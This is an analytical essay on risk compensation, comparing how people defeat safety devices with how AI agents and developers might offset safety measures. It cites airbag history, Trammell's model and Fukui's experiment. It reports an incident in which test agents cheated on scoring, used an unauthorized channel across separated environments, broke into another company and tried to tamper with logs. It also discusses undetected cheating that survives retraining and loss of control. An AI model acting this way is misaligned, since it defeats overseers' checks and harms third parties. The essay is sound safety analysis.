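Designers have to guess how people will respond to a machine until people use it. Accident reports are a slow way to find out. After n machine-years without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n accidents per machine-year (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If a manufacturer has 50 machines in use for two years and hears of no accidents, there could still be about one every 33 machine-years.

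People defeat safety devices much more often than they have accidents, so checking for defeated devices gives an earlier warning. If people have defeated a guard on 5% of machines, an inspector who checks 60 machines has a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Regulators and carmakers learned about the dangers of airbags mainly from deaths. Because many Americans did not wear seat belts, the US government required airbags to protect an unbelted adult male dummy in a 30 mph crash test, and manufacturers made them inflate with great force. These airbags depended much less on the driver's cooperation, but they could kill someone sitting too close, even in a minor crash. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags. Most of the victims were unbelted or improperly restrained, and many were children. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but the tests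 with adult dummies had not shown the danger to a baby in a rear-facing seat.

In 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers reduce the force with which airbags inflate, and it later required tests with dummies of children and small women. Almost 90% of the deaths caused by airbags were in vehicles made before 1998, many of which stayed on the road for years afterward. For people at particular risk, such as babies who had to ride in the front, NHTSA allowed dealers to install a switch that turned the airbag off. But an adult who later sat in that seat had a working airbag only if someone remembered to turn it back on.

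## Whether this record shows that engineering can handle optimizers

An *optimizer* is a component that selects its actions by how well they serve a goal, and so changes them when its surroundings change. A guard switch isn't one, but the machinist who tapes it down is. Some AI researchers expect advanced AI systems to be optimizers too, and doubt that ordinary engineering can keep them safe. The history of safety devices suggests a reply:

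1. Engineered systems have long contained optimizers, namely the people who operate them.
2. Many of these systems became much safer anyway, through ordinary testing and redesign.
3. Advanced AI systems are similar enough to people for the same methods to work on them.

If all three premises are true, engineers can expect to make AI safe much as they made cars and factory machines safer. The earlier sections on drivers, nurses and press operators leave little doubt about the first premise, but the other two need closer examination.

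### Two meanings of "engineering"

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, come closest to defending the conclusion that engineering can handle optimizers. They reject the idea that AI is so novel that people must reinvent safety. From disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, they conclude that risk arises from the whole system of machines, people, incentives and management. They think AI developers concentrate too much on improving the model, since accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. They claim that a better approach would reduce the risk, but not that it would make AI safe.

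The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt takes the opposite side in *Complex systems are hard to control*. He classes neural networks with traffic, ecosystems and financial markets as *complex adaptive systems*, whose many parts respond to each other and to their environment. Such systems are often hard to control. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people took less care when case numbers fell and more when they rose, so many policies did surprisingly little to slow the spread. This is much like Wilde's loop, except that people heard about case numbers all the time. Steinhardt identifies traditional engineering with reliability, redundancy and modularity (building a system from parts that work separately), and argues that these are not enough for such systems.

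The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Kroll and colleagues also think that reliable components are not enough, and they draw on decades of research into feedback between people and machines, including Leveson's. Steinhardt recommends not building some systems, which matches engineers' own preference for removing a hazard over other ways of controlling it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Emergent Engineering* proposes a new kind of engineering for adaptive systems, in which a small mechanism works with people's incentives instead of against them. An engineer who makes a machine restart faster so that nobody wants to tape down its safety switch is already doing something similar.

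The main disagreement is about the AI model itself. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that the people who run a system are acting in good faith. They also decline to treat AI as a possible source of disaster in its own right, because doing so draws attention away from the systems around it, but that doesn't show that AI can't be one. Steinhardt expects that trained networks may acquire goals nobody intended. If he is right, an analysis that assumes good faith throughout will leave out the most dangerous component.

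### How much the record establishes

Engineering contributed to the long fall in American road deaths per mile, along with policing, medical care and changing habits. The fall would be hard to explain if people always adapted in ways that defeated attempts to protect them. A commenter on Steinhardt's post adds that most of its examples describe a single attempt at control, whereas people who keep trying can learn from the response to each attempt. Carmakers did this when they followed antilock brakes with stability control.

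The Roots of Progress essay *How to tame a complex system*, which isn't about AI, goes further and argues that people have often made complex systems much less dangerous without being able to predict or control them. Nobody can predict the next flood, but engineers can estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood will be and build the levee higher. An autoclave kills the germs on a scalpel without anyone having to know which ones are there.

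The levee is a poor model for an optimizer, however, because the river doesn't rise in response to it. When an engineer makes a guard harder to bypass, the operator may look for another way around it, so the attempts that the guard must withstand depend partly on the guard. Germs are a better comparison, since they evolve and selection doesn't favor the patient's survival for its own sake. People have still cut deaths from infectious disease by orders of magnitude. But germs adapt by blind variation, so they can't study a safeguard such as an autoclave and plan a way to avoid it.

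The record is also much worse where people had strong reasons to resist or exploit a device, as Formula One drivers and the owners of cars with seat belt interlocks did. So the second premise is true mainly of optimizers that gain little from defeating a safeguard and would rather avoid the accident. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, may have incentives closer to a racing driver's than a commuter's if its developers train it hard to raise a score.

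### How AI agents differ from operators

People are limited adapters, and engineers have relied on their limits without always noticing. This table compares them with AI agents.

| | Human operators | AI agents | Effect on the engineer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to avoid the accident | Usually strong, since they may be hurt | Depends on training | Harder if training goes wrong |
| Search for weaknesses | Slow, between other tasks | Fast, with many agents at once | Harder in use, but easier in testing |
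| Coordination | Rare beyond one workplace | Easy wherever agents can exchange messages | Harder |
| Change between generations | Very little | Possibly large with each new model | Old tests go out of date, but faults can be trained away |
| Questioning | They can lie, and remember earlier questions | They can mislead, but testers can rerun them from the same starting point | Probably easier |
| Punishment | They fear injury, dismissal and prosecution | Developers can retrain them or switch them off | Unclear, since a threat may not deter them |

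The wish to avoid the accident matters most. An operator who reaches past a guard risks his own hand, so he will usually stop if he understands the danger. An AI agent doesn't risk injury. It may still be more careful than any operator if it has learned to care about the people near the machine, but if it has learned only to finish the job, explaining the danger won't necessarily change what it does.

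Speed can help agents defeat a safeguard or help engineers test it. As an invented example, suppose that one idea in 100,000 would defeat a certain safeguard. An operator who tries a new idea every week will need about 2,000 years, on average, to find it. A thousand agents that each try one idea a minute will need less than two hours. But engineers can run the same search before anyone uses the system, and a million trials would almost certainly expose the weakness. They can also put the same agent in the same situation thousands of times, which is impossible with a person, who would remember the earlier trials.

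This advantage depends on the agent behaving the same way in the test as in use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. About 1,200 of them, running in environments that were supposed to be separate, used an unauthorized channel. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

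The agents behaved like operators who defeat a guard because it gets in the way of finishing a job, and an engineer would start by fixing the scoring so that cheating gained nothing. But the agents also searched quickly, coordinated across barriers and attacked the records that testers would use to check them, all within about a week. A workforce of 1,200 strangers in separate rooms could hardly have done the same. These agents were working on hacking, so the case doesn't show how agents behave on ordinary office work.

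Retraining also has a weakness, because it can leave behind the cheating that tests miss. Suppose testers examine 1,000 versions of a model, of which 100 cheat clumsily and 10 cheat in ways the test can't detect. Rejecting the clumsy cheats reduces the share of cheating versions from 11% to about 1%, but the test can't detect any of the cheats that remain. Training can be worse than rejecting versions, because it may also turn clumsy cheating into skillful cheating. Steinhardt therefore recommends starting with the best oversight available instead of improving it gradually, so that a model never practices on weak overseers.

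If the agent doing a job and the two models that check it are copies of one another, they are likely to share the same faults. The checks then add much less protection than their number suggests, like barriers that one person can bypass all at once. Steinhardt suggests using models that differ from each other. An excerpt in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* shows that at least one agent in the July incident declined to take part after concluding that another agent's conduct was malicious. So agents don't always act alike, but one refusal does little good if the others carry on.

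### When one failure could be irreversible

Engineers have learned a great deal from accidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers may not get that chance with AI, because the first serious failure could also be the last. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their book's main claim, that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a skeptical review, reports that the two expect such systems to be faster than people and able to copy and modify themselves.

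*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares controlling AI to a space mission. Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing until the craft enters the atmosphere, and mentions the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. But engineers could apply what they learned from that loss to the next mission.

Engineers could still learn from earlier failures, because most failures are smaller than the worst one. If each failure of an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance of being irreversible, engineers have a 90% chance of seeing at least 100 lesser failures first. If the chance is one in ten, they have only a 35% chance of seeing even ten. Only the first case is close to ordinary engineering. More capable systems probably move us toward the second, because they can do more damage when they fail.

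The lesser failures must also resemble the one that engineers want to prevent. A worn switch fails in the same way whether the consequences are large or small. But an AI system that pursued a goal of its own might behave well as long as people could correct it, and then its good record would be little evidence of what it would do once they couldn't. Testers can easily run an agent 30,000 times, and if it never fails, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but only for uses like those they tested.

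Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that the case for extinction depends on questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters most to engineers, because in the years before such a system exists they could learn from failures that people survive. Nobody can settle these questions, but that doesn't support the third premise either, because it depends on the answers being favorable.

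Organizations also have to act on what they learn. Kroll and colleagues point out that before many disasters, including Chernobyl, somebody already knew about the danger. Independent investigation helps organizations act, as it has in transport. One reader of the report on the July incident complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for access, and asked for the kind of access the NTSB gets when it investigates crashes such as the Chase collision.

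### An experiment on "alignment backfire"

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, claims in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) that language models already show something like risk homeostasis. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment. If the claim were right, making AI agents safer could be as futile as Wilde thought better roads were.

In the first experiment, ten agents running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B played people in a closed residential facility. Over 15 turns, the scenario put them under growing pressure to accept coercion and sexual abuse. Depending on the run, none, some or all of them received an extra instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable. A program then scored the conversation for what Fukui calls collective pathology:

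score = private thoughts + sexual content − protective language

Each term is the share of remarks that contain certain keywords or markers, put on a common scale. The program counted text in parentheses or between asterisks as private thoughts.

As the number of instructed agents increased from zero to ten, the score fell from 1.27 to −1.22 when the agents spoke English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 when they spoke Japanese. Fukui calls the rise in Japanese "alignment backfire" and compares it to drivers offsetting the benefit of a safety device.

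Fukui's experiment isn't comparable to risk compensation, because risk compensation is a response to protection and Fukui's instruction doesn't protect anyone. The instruction covers how the agents should behave, and the experiment measures how they behave, so there is no engineering effect for them to offset. The agents also had nothing to gain from taking risks, and the experiment did not measure whether they felt safer or were aiming at any level of risk. Homeostasis would have returned the score to its old level, but the score rose well above that level in Japanese and fell well below it in English.

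It is also doubtful that the Japanese agents behaved worse. When all ten were instructed, they used protective language 1.63 times as often as when none were, and refusals near the end of the scenario rose from 52% to 74%. Protective language lowers the score, so the score can have risen only because private thoughts or sexual content increased by more. A second experiment, in 16 languages, suggests that the increase was in private thoughts. The score rose in eight of the languages, and these differed clearly from the other eight only in the parentheses and asterisks. Fukui reads such remarks as withdrawal from the group, but an agent might also use them to object.

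Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next, showed no backfire in Japanese. The first experiment had only 15 runs per condition, and Fukui had not registered its hypotheses in advance. The instruction was in English even when the agents spoke Japanese, and Fukui acknowledges that this mismatch could explain the result.

A related claim, that instructions to behave safely cause "dissociation" in 15 of the 16 languages, has a different problem. This second score adds private thoughts to protective language and subtracts sexual content. An instruction that works exactly as intended, by producing more protection and less sexual content, therefore raises the dissociation score. (Fukui also credits Peltzman with a finding about mandatory seat belt laws, but the first American state law came nine years after his paper.)

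The study is a good reason to test safety instructions in every language in which people will use a system. To test for risk compensation, an experimenter would have to change the consequences of a mistake and keep the instructions the same. For example, agents could do the same task with and without a reliable way to undo errors, and earn a higher score for working faster. If they became more careless when they could undo their mistakes, that would be the kind of response Peltzman described.

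### Compensation by users and developers

Even if AI agents don't compensate for safety measures, the people who build and use them may. The optimizer is then a person or a company, so the evidence from drivers applies more directly.

Suppose an AI coding assistant makes a serious error in one task out of 20, and a programmer who checks every task catches 90% of the errors. Five errors then get through in every 1,000 tasks. A better assistant makes a serious error in one task out of 100. If the programmer keeps checking every task, one error gets through in 1,000 tasks, but if he stops checking, ten do. He would have to check about 56% of the tasks to let through no more errors than before. The numbers are invented, but Hedlund's conditions all apply. The programmer notices the improvement, it affects his work, he saves time by checking less, and often nobody stops him. People who let a car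 steer for them were in a similar position.

Developers can compensate by releasing more powerful systems sooner. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model more reliable, so a company may feel comfortable releasing a more capable and perhaps more dangerous one.

Trammell analyzes this with a simple model. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses how capable an AI system to deploy. Capability, C, is measured by the benefit it brings the company if nothing goes wrong. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The company maximizes

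e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is how much better it considers life without the AI than a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, provided that S is larger than k, and the probability of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is zero, this probability is about 37% however much safety work anyone does, so the offset share is 100%. If k is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, safety work makes a catastrophe *more* likely. The table shows results for k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

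| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 3 | 97% |

If safety work doubles from 2 to 4 and the company changes nothing, the chance of survival rises from 61% to 78%. Instead, the company triples its capability and the chance falls to 47%, an offset share of about 178%. The company is acting sensibly by its own standards, because safety work has reduced the risk of adding capability, just as Peltzman's padded dashboards reduced the risk of driving fast.

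The right-hand columns look more like the history of aviation, which Trammell uses as an example. When airplanes were extremely dangerous, few people died in them because hardly anyone flew. Making them somewhat safer led to more flights and more deaths. Further safety work then made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from a more reckless pilot and the airlines had no reason to offset the improvement by taking more risks.

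The result therefore depends on whether companies are holding back. A company that already builds the most capable system it can is unable to respond to safety work by building a more capable one, so safety research is most reliable when companies are reckless. A commenter on the post doubted that companies were then showing "meaningful restraint" and thought they might never do so. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected safety concerns to constrain companies more as systems became more dangerous.

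Competition makes compensation more likely. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of rival developers. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how a breakthrough that everyone adopts can leave total risk unchanged, because each company uses it to build a riskier system than its rivals. As in Trammell's model, this stops once better performance becomes too expensive. The announcement describes an offset above 100% as very unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions. Trammell also expects offsets to be partial in most cases. His more extreme results are better read as a warning than as a forecast, because he reaches them by assuming that capability can bring unlimited benefits.

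Both models leave out much of what affects a real company. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, notes that developers take more risk when others bear part of the harm, as drivers do with pedestrians. Customers can have the opposite effect. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build on an AI model want it to be safer because they bear some of the costs of its failures, and competition between them generally increases investment in safety. But that model leaves out catastrophes, which would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

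*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak safety standard can do harm if it applies only to the firms that adapt a general AI model, presumably because the model's creator then leaves safety to them. Suitable standards for both the creator and these firms led to better safety and performance than no regulation. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that cheaper inputs to AI development can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with computing power. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a more capable developer will spend more on safety if extra capability brings it less and less benefit, much as richer people buy safer cars.

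*AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety measures could do harm even if nobody compensates. A rock climber with chalk on her hands can climb higher before she slips, so she has further to fall. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and keeps getting more powerful, a measure that only delays the failure will make the failure worse. The conclusion follows, but the assumptions are strong. If engineers use the delay to find and fix the fault, the failure may never happen.

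Trammell suggests choosing safety work that is hard to offset. Researchers could improve the safety of systems that companies would release anyway, while doing less for the more dangerous ones they are holding back. Governments could limit capability directly. Researchers can also test how dangerous a system is and tell its developer, which may then delay a release it would otherwise have thought safe. The commenter who doubted that companies were holding back thought much technical safety research already has this effect, because it gives developers a more accurate and widely shared picture of the risks.
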